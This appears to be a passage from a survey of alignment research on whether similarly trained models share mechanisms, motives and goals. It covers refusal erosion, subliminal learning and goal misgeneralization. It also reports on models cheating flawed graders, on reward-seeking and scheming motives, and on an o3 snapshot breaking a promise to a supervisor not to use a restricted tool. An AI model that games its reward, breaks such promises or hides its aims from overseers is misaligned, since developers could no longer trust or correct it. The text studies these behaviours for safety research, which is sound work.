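Kumar and colleagues (2025) proposed a more pessimistic view, the fractured entangled representation hypothesis. They began with small networks from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures by repeatedly choosing the variants they liked. Each network takes a pixel's position and returns its color, so the whole picture is its behavior. They then used ordinary training to produce new networks that drew almost exactly the same pictures.

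The networks were very different internally. In the bred network that drew a skull, changing a single weight could open and close the mouth while leaving the rest of the picture intact. In the trained network, changing a weight typically distorted the picture in ways that didn't correspond to its parts. Kumar and colleagues call such a representation fractured because the network handles one idea, such as the symmetry of a face, in separate pieces. They also call it entangled because changing one piece affects unrelated parts of the picture.

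This is unusually clear evidence that matching outputs don't guarantee matching mechanisms, since the networks agree on practically every input they were built for. It is weaker evidence that different seeds produce different mechanisms, because the two kinds of network came from very different processes, and two ordinary training runs might well be fractured in similar ways. Learning to draw a single picture also does little to encourage a network to learn general ideas about faces, and it is still a conjecture that large language models have the same defect.

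The two hypotheses concern different properties of representations, so they do not directly contradict each other. Suppose one network stores two features of an input, x and y, in separate neurons, while another stores (x + y)/√2 in one neuron and (x − y)/√2 in the other. The second representation is a rotated and mirrored copy of the first, so the distances between inputs are the same in both, and comparing each input's nearest neighbors would show no difference. But changing one neuron changes only one feature in the first network and both features in the second. Representations could therefore converge by the measure Huh and colleagues use and still be entangled in the sense that concerns Kumar and colleagues, who suspect that entanglement affects how well a network can learn something new.

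## How matched models respond to further training

Two models that behave alike today can change in different ways when a developer trains them further. After pretraining, a language model usually goes through supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which it learns from sample requests and good responses, and then preference training or reinforcement learning. Later the company may patch it, and customers may fine-tune it on their own data. The usual comparisons of losses or answers measure what two models do with their weights fixed, so they don't test how the weights will respond to the next stage of training.

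### Same outputs, different responses

This can happen even when two models agree on every input. Suppose a small network computes a refusal score for each request by adding the activity of two hidden neurons, and ordinary and harmful requests arrive through separate inputs.

| Network | Activity for an ordinary request | Activity for a harmful request | Score for each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate neurons | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 1 |
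| Shared neurons | (½, ½) | (½, ½) | 1 |

Both networks are linear, so they also agree on every mixture of the two requests. Now a developer trains both to give ordinary requests a lower score, and never shows them a harmful one. A small training step on request x changes the score of another request x′ by about

−η × (error on x) × K(x′, x),

where η is the step size and K measures how much the two scores depend on the same weights. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) describes K as the similarity of two inputs in the model's gradient space. Between the ordinary and the harmful request, K is 0 with separate neurons and ½ with shared ones. For the ordinary request with itself, K is 3 and 2½. So a first step that lowers the ordinary score by 0.10 also lowers the harmful score by 0.02 in the shared network, but leaves it unchanged in the separate one.

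*Not all solutions are created equal* (Braun, Grant and Saxe, 2025) proves that two-layer linear networks can compute the same function with almost any pattern of hidden activity, so networks with identical outputs can differ widely inside. Rescaling a ReLU neuron's weights leaves the network's function unchanged but can alter its response to further training. The effect of a small training step is proportional to the sum of the squared incoming and outgoing weights, so changing them from 1 and 1 to 2 and ½ raises that sum from 2 to 4.25. Whether this difference matters also depends on the training method, since *Path-SGD* (2015) proposed a training rule that rescaling does not affect.

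### Refusal erosion

Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026), in *Similar Models Learn Differently*, looked for hidden differences of this kind in language models. They started with a checkpoint of OLMo-2-1B, a model with about a billion parameters, taken early in pretraining, after 49 billion tokens. They then trained six branches from that checkpoint, each on 500 million more tokens from a single source: general web text, web text chosen by a different filter, writing about norms and AI conduct, safety text, mathematical web pages, or synthetic educational text. The safety text contained harmful scenarios, unsafe draft answers, and critiques or revisions of those drafts.

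Every branch then went through the same training stages. SFT used 100,000 examples, some of which taught the model to refuse harmful requests. Preference training used 60,000 pairs of responses and direct preference optimization (DPO), which raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one. The preferences concerned helpfulness, so any loss of refusal was a side effect. Lu and colleagues ran these stages with three seeds.

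After SFT, the web-text and safety-text branches differed by about one point on refusal, general ability and instruction following, and the safety-text branch was never ahead. Across all six branches, the scores were within a few points of one another. The match in general ability is not very informative because the models scored about 25% on MMLU, which is chance level for a four-option test.

Lu and colleagues define refusal erosion as the drop in refusal during the next stage:

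erosion = refusal rate after SFT − refusal rate after preference training.

This separates how much refusal a model starts with from how much it loses. The table gives the drop in refusal, in percentage points, on three sets of harmful requests, from which the researchers had removed prompts that overlapped with the safety text.

| Test | Web-text branch | Safety-text branch |
|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 11.7 | 8.4 |
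| BeaverTails | 33.0 | 27.8 |
| XSTest-unsafe | 51.9 | 35.7 |
| Average | 32.2 | 24.0 |

The safety-text branch started with a refusal rate of 88.2%, slightly below the web-text branch's 89.5%, but ended about seven points above the web-text branch's final rate. Its refusal rate eroded by 8.2 points less, with a standard deviation of 0.9 across seeds.

Extra training alone doesn't explain this, since both branches had the same amount. A version that skipped the 500 million tokens lost 37.8 points. Imitation of refusal phrases probably doesn't explain it either, because the text about norms contained more of these phrases but didn't consistently protect refusal. Filtered web text and mathematics didn't protect it either. Synthetic educational text partly did, and after preference training that branch's overall refusal rate was not significantly different from the safety-text branch's. The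 protective effect is therefore not unique to text about safety.

The order of the training text also mattered. Lu and colleagues trained two further branches on the same filtered web text and safety text, but in opposite orders. Averaged over the three tests, the branch trained on the safety text last lost about 21 points, and the one trained on it first lost about 36. A list of the training data without its order would not have been enough to predict this difference.

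Reinforcement learning produced a similar difference. The researchers rewarded the web-text and safety-text models for finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers, a task unrelated to refusal. Both learned it about equally well, reaching accuracies of 59.4% and 58.7%, but the web-text model lost 16.9 points of refusal and the safety-text model lost 6.1. After training on a different arithmetic task, they lost 18.2 and 10.5 points.

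The direction was the same in a second model family. With Pythia-1B, the two branches lost 25.3 and 10.5 points during preference training. They were less well matched beforehand, with refusal rates of 84.3% and 79.6%, so Lu and colleagues treat this as supporting evidence only.

The effect shrank when the last 500 million tokens were a smaller part of the model's history. At the original branching point, they amounted to about 1% of prior training, and the protection was 9.1 points on the unfiltered test prompts. At 504 billion tokens, they amounted to 0.1%, and the protection was 3.0 points with a standard deviation of 4.5, too noisy to distinguish from zero. At four trillion tokens, it was about 0.5 points. Shortening the window at the original branching point also weakened the effect, though 50 million tokens, again about 0.1% of prior training, still produced a clear one. At the end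 of a four-trillion-token run, 0.1% would be 4 billion tokens and 1% would be 40 billion. Lu and colleagues didn't test windows of that size, so the result at four trillion tokens doesn't rule out a larger effect in mature models.

### What the experiment leaves open

Lu and colleagues infer a hidden difference from how the branches respond, but they don't identify a mechanism. For one seed, they ruled out the simplest explanation, that preference training barely changed the safety-text model, because the weights of both models moved by almost exactly the same relative amount. Changes in internal activity were also similar in size, and a probe for an internal direction associated with refusal didn't cleanly separate the models.

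Other behavioral tests might reveal the difference. The refusal tests used only the response that each model produced by choosing the most likely token at every step. A model that is only slightly more likely to refuse than comply would look the same on these tests as one that is much more likely to refuse, but a little further training could make the first comply. Comparing the probabilities of refusal after SFT might have predicted the erosion.

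The three seeds also covered only SFT and later stages. Each main branch comes from a single run of its 500-million-token window, so the standard deviation leaves out chance variation in that stage. A rebuilt safety-text branch trained on only one pass through its corpus gave broadly similar results, so the original results are less likely to be an accident of one run. The higher refusal rate does not establish that the safety-text branch is safer, because that branch also refused more harmless requests, and a classifier for harmful content in the responses showed at most a weak difference between the two branches.

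Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) used a much stricter match in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*. They trained a 100-million-parameter model on English and Korean, and an "oracle" with the same architecture on English only. They then trained the bilingual model to reproduce the oracle's full next-token probabilities on text in both languages, until the KL divergence was close to zero. They also trained a randomly initialized model to imitate the oracle in the same way.

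All three models now behaved as if they had never learned Korean. But when Lee and colleagues trained them on Korean text, the formerly bilingual model learned it much faster than the other two, which learned at about the same speed as each other. The same happened with multiplication and division. Unlike the refusal tests, this comparison covered whole probability distributions, so a difference between weak and strong preferences can't easily explain the result. The models were small, but the finding matters to a developer who wants to remove a dangerous skill, because a model can behave like one that never had the skill and still relearn it quickly.

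### Predicting the response

Developers often choose the model with the best current score for the next stage of training. Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues (2025) found in *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training* that this score can be a poor guide to performance after that stage. In one set of experiments with Llama3-8B, scores after supervised fine-tuning (SFT) explained only 43% of the variation in scores after reinforcement learning. Repeating the same SFT examples many times could raise the score before reinforcement learning and lower it afterward. Loss on held-out examples and the share of problems that a model solves at least once in many attempts were better predictors. Measuring more than the average score can therefore reveal some differences between models before further training.

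*No Second Run* (2026) proposes measuring the response itself. It fine-tunes each model on increasing amounts of data N and fits the line

score = b + k × log₁₀(N/N₀),

where N₀ is the amount at the first measurement. The slope k is the gain from ten times as much data, so two models with the same b and different k start level and then separate. During the pretraining of a 30-billion-parameter model, the average score stayed around 65 between two snapshots, while the score after a short round of SFT rose from 70.5 to 72.9. The tests before and after SFT were different, however, and the researchers didn't repeat SFT with several seeds, so this is only suggestive.

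The path within a single stage may matter too. In *The Viscosity of Logic*, Pollanen (2026) tested for hysteresis, in which a system's final state depends on a setting's past values as well as its present one. The setting was β, which controls how far preference training can move a model from its starting point. One group of Mistral-7B models trained for 200 steps at β = 0.01. Another trained for 200 steps at 0.02 and then 200 at 0.01. Pollanen scored each model by how much more probability it gave to correct answers than to incorrect ones.

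| Skill | 0.01 throughout | 0.02, then 0.01 | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | +0.29 | −0.12 | 0.032 |
| Output format | −0.76 | −1.02 | 0.021 |
| Resisting false claims | −0.75 | −1.71 | 0.109 |

The experiment used only five seeds and two to four questions per skill. The drop in resistance to false claims was not significant, and a rank-based test for logic gave p = 0.0625, the lowest possible value with five pairs. The bigger problem is that the second group trained for twice as many steps. Without a group that trained at 0.01 for all 400 steps, the experiment can't establish whether the earlier setting or the extra training caused the damage.

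Models with a shared history can also respond predictably to further training. *What Will Post-Training Fix?* (2026) compared separate post-training runs from the same base model and found that they tended to improve on the same problems. The median correlation between the gains of different families of runs was 0.50 for one base model and 0.33 for another. An existing run was a better guide to a new run than any measurement of the base model alone.

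### Subliminal learning

The clearest sign that a model's ancestry affects its learning is subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues described in 2025. They gave a "teacher" model a trait, such as a preference for cats, and had it write sequences of numbers. They removed anything that wasn't a number, then fine-tuned a "student" model on the sequences, and the student often came to prefer cats too. The trait passed on when teacher and student came from the same base model, but not when the two were initialized independently.

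The explanation relies on the teacher and student starting from the same weights. Suppose the teacher's weights then change by a small amount Δ. Its outputs change by about JΔ, where J is the matrix of each output's sensitivity to each weight. If the student takes a small step to reduce its squared distance from those outputs, its weights change by ηJᵀJΔ, where η sets the step size. The component of this change along Δ is proportional to |JΔ|², which can't be negative, so the student moves toward the teacher, or at least not away from it, whatever the text is about. A student that starts from different weights has a different J, so this guarantee no longer holds.

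Later work shows that a shared starting point helps but isn't essential. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) tested small Pythia models that differed in initial weights, data order or both. They counted how many students favored the teacher's animal more than any control student did, and measured how much those students' preference rose.

| What teacher and student share | Students above every control | Median rise among them, in points |
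|---|---|---|
| The same base model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Initial weights only | 47% | 6.0 |
| Data order only | 16% | 1.9 |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 |

The advantage of a shared base disappeared when students learned from the teacher's full next-token probabilities instead of the numbers it generated. Tang and colleagues also found that snapshots from one pretraining run differed in how readily they picked up a preference, so even models from the same run can respond differently to further training.

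Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, consider the effect fragile. LoRA is a form of fine-tuning that saves compute by training only a small add-on to the weights. In their experiments, mostly on larger models than Tang's, transfer was strongest with add-ons of intermediate size and vanished when the researchers trained all the weights. It usually faded if the system prompt, the standing instruction placed before a conversation, differed between training and testing. Tang and colleagues found transfer when they trained all the weights of a small Pythia model, so LoRA isn't necessary. Together, these results suggest that the student's response depends on the training method as well as on the two models.

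### What "the same model" must mean

If training will continue, whether two models count as the same depends on the next stage. Running that stage on each model with several seeds should produce the same range of results at the level that matters, such as test scores, refusals or goals that persist through a second stage of training. Models with identical weights meet this standard if the rest of the training setup is also the same. For other models, a developer has to run the stage, or a smaller version of it, on both and compare the changes.

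A result from one training stage may not hold for another. When Lu and colleagues replaced their preference data with a smaller set of human votes, the gap in erosion between the same two branches fell from 8.2 points to 2.3. A company that has tested how Alder responds to one customer's data therefore can't assume that Birch will respond the same way, or that Alder will respond the same way to another customer's data. It can record each model's base, training data and the order of that data, and repeat its safety tests after every stage. If it releases the weights, other people will choose the later stages, and the company can test only the ones it anticipates.

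## Goals and motives

To say that a model has a goal is to claim that one aim explains its choices, even in situations that nobody has tested. Training provides little direct evidence for such a claim, because different goals can lead to the same actions throughout training. Langosco and colleagues demonstrated this in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022). They trained agents on a video game that rewarded them for reaching a coin, which was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin, the agents often ran past it to the end. They still handled the game's jumps and obstacles well, but they had not learned to seek the coin. The test doesn't show whether they were aiming for the wall at the end or just running right, since either would make them miss the coin.

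### Three explanations of one choice

More tests would help with the coin agent. But Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a problem that would remain even after observing everything an agent would ever do. An agent's behavior results from its goal and its way of choosing actions, and many combinations of the two can produce the same behavior.

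Suppose a test is faulty and Alder can write either the correct function or a rigged one that passes. It always writes the correct one. Let R be a goal that assigns 1 to the correct function and 0 to the rigged one. At least three explanations fit this behavior.

| Explanation | Value of correct function | Value of rigged function | How it chooses | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competent pursuer of R | 1 | 0 | Takes the highest value | Correct function |
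| Perfect anti-optimizer of −R | −1 | 0 | Takes the lowest value | Correct function |
| Fixed rule with no goal | None | None | Always writes the correct function | Correct function |

The anti-optimizer's goal is to write the rigged function, but it always chooses the action that least serves its goal, so it never writes it. Adding more situations doesn't rule it out, because reversing both the goal and the way of choosing leaves the behavior unchanged in every situation.

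A preference for simple explanations doesn't help much either, if simplicity means the length of the shortest program that expresses the explanation. Adding two minus signs turns a program for the competent pursuer into one for the anti-optimizer. The program for the fixed rule can't be much longer than either, since any program that combines a goal with a way of choosing already determines what the agent will do. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that one needs further assumptions about how the agent reasons, which can't be inferred from its behavior.

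The three explanations predict the same actions, so the difference between them matters little for prediction. It matters when someone separates the goal from the agent. If a company inferred from the second row that Alder values rigged functions, and gave that goal to a more competent system, the new system would write rigged functions. Comparing goals across runs also requires making the same assumption about competence for every run. The usual assumption is that a capable model mostly does what it believes will serve its goal, which seems reasonable for a model that plans well.

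Under that assumption, the remaining uncertainty is about untested situations. *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* argues that reward determines motives even less than it determines actions. A grader can compare two patches but not the reasons for writing them, and many motives could produce the same well-rewarded patch. In response to the objection that "motives" are only a human interpretation of patterns in behavior, the post cites cases where changing the apparent reason for an action changes what the model does elsewhere. For example, fine-tuning on insecure code causes broad misalignment, but this effect largely disappears if the training examples present the code as teaching material. The post accepts that none of these results cleanly isolates the effect of motives.

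### When training favors the commoner motive

A simple model shows when reinforcement learning should make motives converge. Researchers at Geodesic, a group that studies how a model's state before reinforcement learning affects the result, analyzed it in 2026. In the version that follows, the model acts on one motive in each attempt at a task, and chooses motive i with probability

p_i = exp(θ_i) / Σ exp(θ_j).

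This formula, called a softmax, turns any list of numbers θ into probabilities that add up to 1. Let r_i be the average reward when the model acts on motive i, and r̄ = Σ p_i r_i the average reward overall. Raising θ_i increases p_i and lowers the other probabilities in proportion to their size, so the slope of the average reward is

∂r̄/∂θ_i = p_i (r_i − r̄).

Training moves each θ in proportion to this slope. A motive gains when it earns more than average, and it gains faster when the model acts on it often, because the grader can reward a motive only when the model acts on it. Since log(p_i/p_j) = θ_i − θ_j, the log-ratio of two motives changes at the rate

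p_i (r_i − r̄) − p_j (r_j − r̄).

If both earn the same reward r, this becomes

(p_i − p_j)(r − r̄).

The second factor is positive as long as the model sometimes acts on a motive that earns less than r. The sign of the product therefore depends on which motive is more common, and that motive's lead grows.

A coding assistant might fail 90% of its tasks, succeed in 6% of attempts because it aims to help, and succeed in 4% because it aims for a high score. Success earns a reward of 1 and failure earns 0. The log-ratio of helping to score-seeking initially grows at (0.06 − 0.04) × (1 − 0.10) = 0.018 per unit of training, where a unit is the step size times the number of steps. Its later values can be calculated exactly because training keeps constant both the sum of the three θs and the difference between exp(−θ) for the two successful motives.

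| Success rate | Helping | Score-seeking | Ratio | Growth of log-ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6.0% | 4.0% | 1.5 | 0.018 |
| 50% | 34.6% | 15.4% | 2.2 | 0.096 |
| 90% | 73.5% | 16.5% | 4.4 | 0.057 |
| 99% | 91.5% | 7.5% | 12.2 | 0.008 |

Score-seeking becomes more common at first and then declines, even though it always earns full reward. Most of the separation happens while the model is learning the task. By the time the model succeeds 99% of the time, it has almost no reward left to gain, and the ratio grows slowly.

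If the two motives' starting points were swapped, the success rates would be exactly the same, but the model would end up seeking a high score in 91.5% of attempts. So in this setup, runs converge in motive if the same motive starts ahead in all of them. Assistants fine-tuned from one base model might meet that condition, but separately pretrained assistants might not.

### The effect of chance

This calculation uses the exact slope. Real training estimates it from a small group of attempts, which gives the seed another way to affect the result. If the assistant above makes eight attempts at its first task, there is a 43% chance that all of them fail and it learns nothing. There is a 29% chance that the group includes at least one helpful success and no score-seeking one, and an 18% chance of the reverse, in which case the first step strengthens the rarer motive instead of the more common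 one. Later steps can undo this, but each step that strengthens the rarer motive makes another such step more likely.

Geodesic simulated this with two equally rewarded actions that started out equally common. Exact training would have kept them equally common, but the simulated runs drifted toward one or the other. The runs varied less when the groups were larger and the steps smaller.

A small language model gave a similar result when its reward ruled out very little. In *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*, Zhong (2026) trained a 2-billion-parameter model 60 times on questions that were mostly about itself. After each answer, the model chose its own reward from 0 to 9. Thirty runs used one wording of the request for a rating and thirty used another. All 60 started from the same weights and saw the same prompts in the same order, but they ended with different personas. One described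 its feelings much as a person would, one sounded like a Party loyalist, and one wrote hyphenated word salad. Zhong calls this a toy project, and it measured what the models wrote about themselves, not their goals. It shows how far runs with different seeds can diverge when many kinds of behavior can earn a high reward.

The softmax model gives every motive its own θ, but motives in a network share weights, so rewarding one could strengthen another. It also assumes one motive per action. Geodesic suggests that a language model might instead act on several motives at once, and lists other versions of the softmax model as open questions.

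### A small difference in reward

Two motives will rarely lead to exactly the same reward. Geodesic considers a model that can honestly solve 80% of its tasks but can pass the tests every time by cheating. Honest attempts earn an average reward of 0.8, while cheating earns 1.

Suppose the model starts with 9% honest attempts, 1% cheating and 90% failure, so the average reward is 0.082. The log-ratio of cheating to honesty changes at

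0.01 × (1 − 0.082) − 0.09 × (0.8 − 0.082) ≈ −0.055.

Honesty pulls ahead even though it earns less, because the model tries it nine times as often. Once failure from lack of effort or skill in choosing an approach has disappeared, only the two motives remain. If c is the share of attempts that cheat and d the difference in reward, the log-ratio then changes at

2d × c(1 − c),

which is always positive. Cheating now gains, and in the end it takes over.

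With d = 0.2, cheating needs about 270 units of training to grow from 1% of attempts to half, and with d = 0.02 it would need about 2,700. For comparison, a model choosing only between honest attempts and failure would need about 17 units to raise honest attempts from 10% to 90%. A developer who examined the model soon after it learned the task would find it almost entirely honest and might conclude that training had settled, even though cheating would later become common.

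If training lasts long enough, runs converge on the motive that earns more reward, however small the difference. When motives earn equal reward, the result depends on the starting point and chance. When the grader is flawed, all runs converge on the motive that exploits the flaw, and chance can make this happen sooner. In Geodesic's simulations, some starting points that stayed honest under exact training occasionally led to cheating, because the model happened to cheat early and learned from it.

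Differences in reward can also favor the intended motive. If a model with a hidden aim sometimes gives up reward during training to act on that aim, it gets slightly less reward than it would for honest helpfulness, so training slowly weakens the aim relative to honest helpfulness.

### The same training curve with different motives

Geodesic extends the model to new situations by giving each motive two sets of probabilities, one for its actions in training and one for its actions elsewhere. An aligned motive usually completes the task in both settings. A misaligned motive acts the same way in training but usually fails the task elsewhere, and an ineffective motive usually fails in both. A motive's reward is the average reward of its actions in training, so the aligned and misaligned motives earn the same amount, and their competition follows the equal-reward formula above.

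The researchers compared three runs with the same low initial success rate but different mixtures of the two successful motives. The runs were indistinguishable in training, but only the one that began with more of the aligned motive performed well outside it. If helping always succeeded in the new setting and score-seeking always failed, the run in the earlier table would succeed 91.5% of the time, and a run with the two motives' shares swapped would succeed 7.5% of the time.

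This result follows from the assumptions, so it shows that such a divergence is possible, but not that it is common. Barzdukas and colleagues (2026), whose work Geodesic cites, found similar behavior in language models. They fine-tuned models on mixtures of transcripts to instill a known blend of behaviors, then applied reinforcement learning. But they had instilled the competing behaviors themselves, and a production model may not contain two such clearly separate motives.

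### Goals in maze agents

In a larger experiment, Brown and Young (2026) studied how agents' goals depend on their training. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, they trained agents to find an object in mazes that changed with every attempt. The object was one of 12, each with one of three colors and one of four shapes. Agents received a reward of 1 for reaching it and a penalty of 0.1 for every other move. The main analysis covers 108 agents: 12 trained on a single object and 96 trained on one object and then another, for 3 million steps per object.

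Brown and Young then put two objects in each maze and recorded which one the agent reached first. They tested every pair from a set of 24 objects, some with a color or shapes that the agents had never seen, and ran 100 attempts per pair. These agents had seen only one object at a time in training, so they had never needed to choose sensibly between two.

To check whether the choices were coherent, the researchers gave each object a score and modeled the chance of choosing A over B as

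1 / (1 + exp(score(B) − score(A))).

If A scores 1, B scores 0 and C scores −1, an agent should prefer A to B 73% of the time, B to C 73% of the time, and A to C 88% of the time. No set of scores could fit an agent that preferred A to B, B to C and C to A. Brown and Young fitted the scores to three quarters of the pairs and used them to predict which object each agent would choose more often in the remaining pairs. The predictions were right for 89.7% of those pairs.

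This is good evidence that the agents' choices follow a consistent ranking. It is weaker evidence that the agents value the objects in the ranking, because an agent that noticed some shapes more easily than others would also produce a consistent ranking. Shape did influence choices more than color, and crosses had the strongest effect, which fits earlier findings about how image networks learn.

Goals from the first stage of training persisted after the second. Agents trained to seek one object and then another still tended to choose objects with the first one's color or shape, even if the second object had neither. When the two objects shared a feature, the agents valued that feature more and the second object's new feature much less than they would have otherwise.

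The softmax reasoning may explain why. Suppose an agent's chance of going to the goal is P = 1/(1 + exp(−v)), where v is the value of the goal's shape plus the value of its color. The slope of P with respect to either value is P(1 − P), which is 0.25 when P is 0.5. If the shape is already familiar and P is 0.95, the slope is only 0.0475, so the agent learns to value the new color about a fifth as fast as it would at P = 0.5. The agent already gets most of the reward by pursuing the shape, so valuing the color can add little.

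When the two objects shared a feature, swapping the stages could therefore also change an agent's final preferences considerably. Similarly, the order of text affected how well refusal persisted in the experiment by Lu and colleagues.

These results show that agents' preferences are sensitive to the training recipe, but they don't measure the effect of the seed, because Brown and Young trained only one agent per recipe. There is some indirect evidence that the seed's effect is limited. Brown and Young also built a model of how a few values change during training, and it predicted the agents' choices well from the recipe alone, including for types of recipe they hadn't used to fit it. The model couldn't have done this if the seed had determined most of an agent's preferences.

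### Whether language models share utilities

*Utility Engineering* (Mazeika and colleagues, 2025) concluded that language models' values converge. The researchers asked models to choose between pairs of described outcomes, then gave the outcomes numbers, called utilities, that best fit each model's choices. Larger and more capable models made choices that fit a set of utilities better, and their utilities were also more alike, which the researchers call utility convergence.

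The comparison covers models from different developers, which learn from much of the same text and then receive similar training to be helpful and harmless. It provides little evidence about training runs that differ only in random seed. It also has the same baseline problem as shared wrong answers. Nearly any model that understands the questions will prefer a cured disease to a new epidemic, so agreement on easy comparisons can rise with understanding alone.

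A more basic criticism is that the answers may not reflect stable preferences. In *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025), Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell tested methods for measuring the cultural values of language models and found that results depended heavily on how the researchers presented the questions. Agreement with a culture on one set of issues didn't reliably predict agreement on others, and telling a model to adopt a particular culture's perspective had erratic effects.

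Some kinds of instability can look like coherence. When researchers ask each question in both orders and average the answers, as Mazeika and colleagues did, a model that always picks the first option will choose every outcome half the time. Equal utilities fit these averages perfectly, so the model appears indifferent between all outcomes. A model with these results may sometimes be indifferent, but it could also have ignored the content of the questions.

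Averages over many questions can be reliable even when individual answers are unstable, so the convergence result can still be meaningful. But models given the same wording may agree partly because they respond to it in the same way. A stronger test would check whether the utilities agree across different wordings, and whether they predict what the models do when they can act on the outcomes and not just describe a choice. The maze experiment did test actions, since its scores came from where the agents went.

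### Why varied training might favor seeking reward

There is also a theoretical argument that motives should converge, possibly on seeking reward. A habit such as "add comments" earns reward only in some tasks, while the aim of pleasing the grader is useful in any task with a grader the model can understand. Training on many kinds of task might therefore strengthen this general aim more than any task-specific habit.

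*Physics of RL*, a post on toy scaling laws for reward-seeking, describes this mathematically. In each attempt at a task, the model either reasons about reward or doesn't. Both approaches can in principle reach perfect performance, and each improves in proportion to how often the model uses it. What the model learns in one environment (one kind of task) partly carries over to others.

For example, suppose that learning to reason about reward in one environment has a tenth as much effect in each of the others. Training on 100 environments then strengthens this reasoning in each of them 1 + 99 × 0.1 = 10.9 times as fast as training on one environment would. A habit that doesn't carry over between environments develops no faster with 100 environments than with one.

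In the toy model, reward-seeking can start out very rare and still dominate after training if there are enough environments. Each tenfold drop in its initial probability multiplies the number of environments required by about the same factor. The result holds only if reasoning about reward gives the model an advantage on average and carries over between environments at least as well as the local skills do.

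Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., December 2026) introduces a more general framework. It breaks down the pressures that make a trait more or less common during reinforcement learning into measurable quantities. It also predicts that, with the same amount of computation, more varied training favors strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward. The researchers tested the framework on several language models and training setups, whereas the earlier toy model had no such tests.

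The conditions may not hold. A commenter on *Physics of RL* pointed out that arithmetic also works in many environments and has nothing to do with seeking reward. Another objection was that the model ignores the extra work of reasoning about the grader. If pleasing the grader still requires the local skill in every environment, training might favor the skill on its own.

Helping the user is also a general aim. If the grader always rewarded help, Alder and Birch would score equally, and under the equal-reward formula the motive that was more common at the start would have the advantage. Variety can remove narrow habits without giving either of two broad motives an advantage. Seeking reward has a clear advantage only where the grader rewards something other than what the user wants, and the calculation for cheating applies in those cases.

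### Measuring reward-seeking

The strongest evidence about this motive in a large model comes from *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026), which defines reward-seeking as the degree to which a model's behavior depends on what it believes the grader rewards. When the grader rewards what the developer wants, a reward-seeker and a model that follows the developer's intentions act alike. Ordinary tests can't distinguish them, so the researchers change the model's beliefs instead.

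The researchers fine-tuned two copies of a model on invented articles and other documents. One copy's documents described a grader that rewards a certain style of code and a developer that prefers the opposite. The other copy's documents reversed the two preferences. The researchers used documents instead of a simpler prompt because a capable model might disbelieve a prompt's claim about the grader or recognize the test.

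Using only one copy would also be misleading. If a model starts to write list comprehensions (a compact way of building lists in Python) after reading that the grader likes them, it may just have had them brought to its attention, or have inferred that users like them too. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, a shorter account of the same work, therefore defines the grader gap as

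rate of the style when the grader prefers it and the developer doesn't − rate when the developer prefers it and the grader doesn't.

The gap would be 100 points for a model that cared only about the grader and −100 points for one that cared only about the developer.

Højmark and colleagues applied the method to snapshots from a reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model, before any safety training. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool and then found that it needed the tool to finish the task. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

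| Snapshot | Documents say the grader rewards finishing the task | Documents say the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

On coding style, gaps involving the grader tended to grow through training, while gaps between other pairs, such as users and the developer, stayed roughly flat. If the late snapshot had simply been better at absorbing what the documents said, it should also have responded more strongly to documents about other authorities. The method also gave sensible results on models with known aims. When the researchers trained one copy of another model to please the user, one to please the grader and one to please the developer, each copy showed the largest gap in favor of its own target on short Python tasks.

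Both snapshots come from one run, so the result shows how a motive changed during training, but not whether separate runs converge. A second o3 run might have shown the same trend or a much weaker one. The change also varied across tests, and Højmark and colleagues treat reward-seeking as something that depends on the kind of situation a model is in, rather than as a single trait it either has or lacks.

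*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried the method on Olmo 3, an open model with published snapshots from before and after reinforcement learning with automatically checkable rewards, and did not find the effect. This doesn't count strongly against the original finding, because it was one person's project during a training course and Olmo 3 differs from o3 in many ways. But it suggests that reinforcement learning doesn't produce reward-seeking under every recipe.

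### Several motives that fit equally well

Even a large grader gap is consistent with more than one goal. A model might pursue the grader's approval for its own sake, or as a way to avoid modification and gain influence later. Højmark and colleagues count both as reward-seeking, because in both cases the model's behavior depends on its beliefs about the grader.

Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* further divides the possible motives into three broad types. It starts from the idea that training selects for motives that lead a model to act in ways that give it influence once it is in use, and all three types can do well under that selection. Fitness-seekers want this influence itself or something that directly leads to it, such as reward. Schemers want something that the influence would let them achieve. The third type is a kludge, a collection of narrower motives that together happen to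 produce well-rewarded behavior.

Reward-seeking is only one form of fitness-seeking. A model could want a high total reward for the whole episode, meaning all the actions that share a reward. Or each action could aim only at its own return, the sum of the rewards that follow it, with later ones counting for less:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Language models often receive a single reward at the end of a task. Redwood Research notes that a model that wants the highest total reward for the episode then behaves the same way as one that wants the highest return, which discounts later rewards. Under other rewards, the two can behave differently. Suppose the discount factor γ is 0.5, and a model can have a reward of 1 now or 1.5 one step later. The first model waits for the larger reward, while the second takes the reward now because the later one adds only 0.75 to its return.

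Another kind of fitness-seeker wants developers to keep and deploy it, and will give up reward if that helps. Redwood Research proposes "honest tests" as one way to tell the kinds of fitness-seeker apart. Developers would truthfully offer a model control of its own training in a sealed environment and see what it did. A model that wanted reward on the current episode should set its reward to the maximum. One that wanted to stay in use should refrain, since developers might not deploy a model that did this. A schemer would have a similar reason to refrain.

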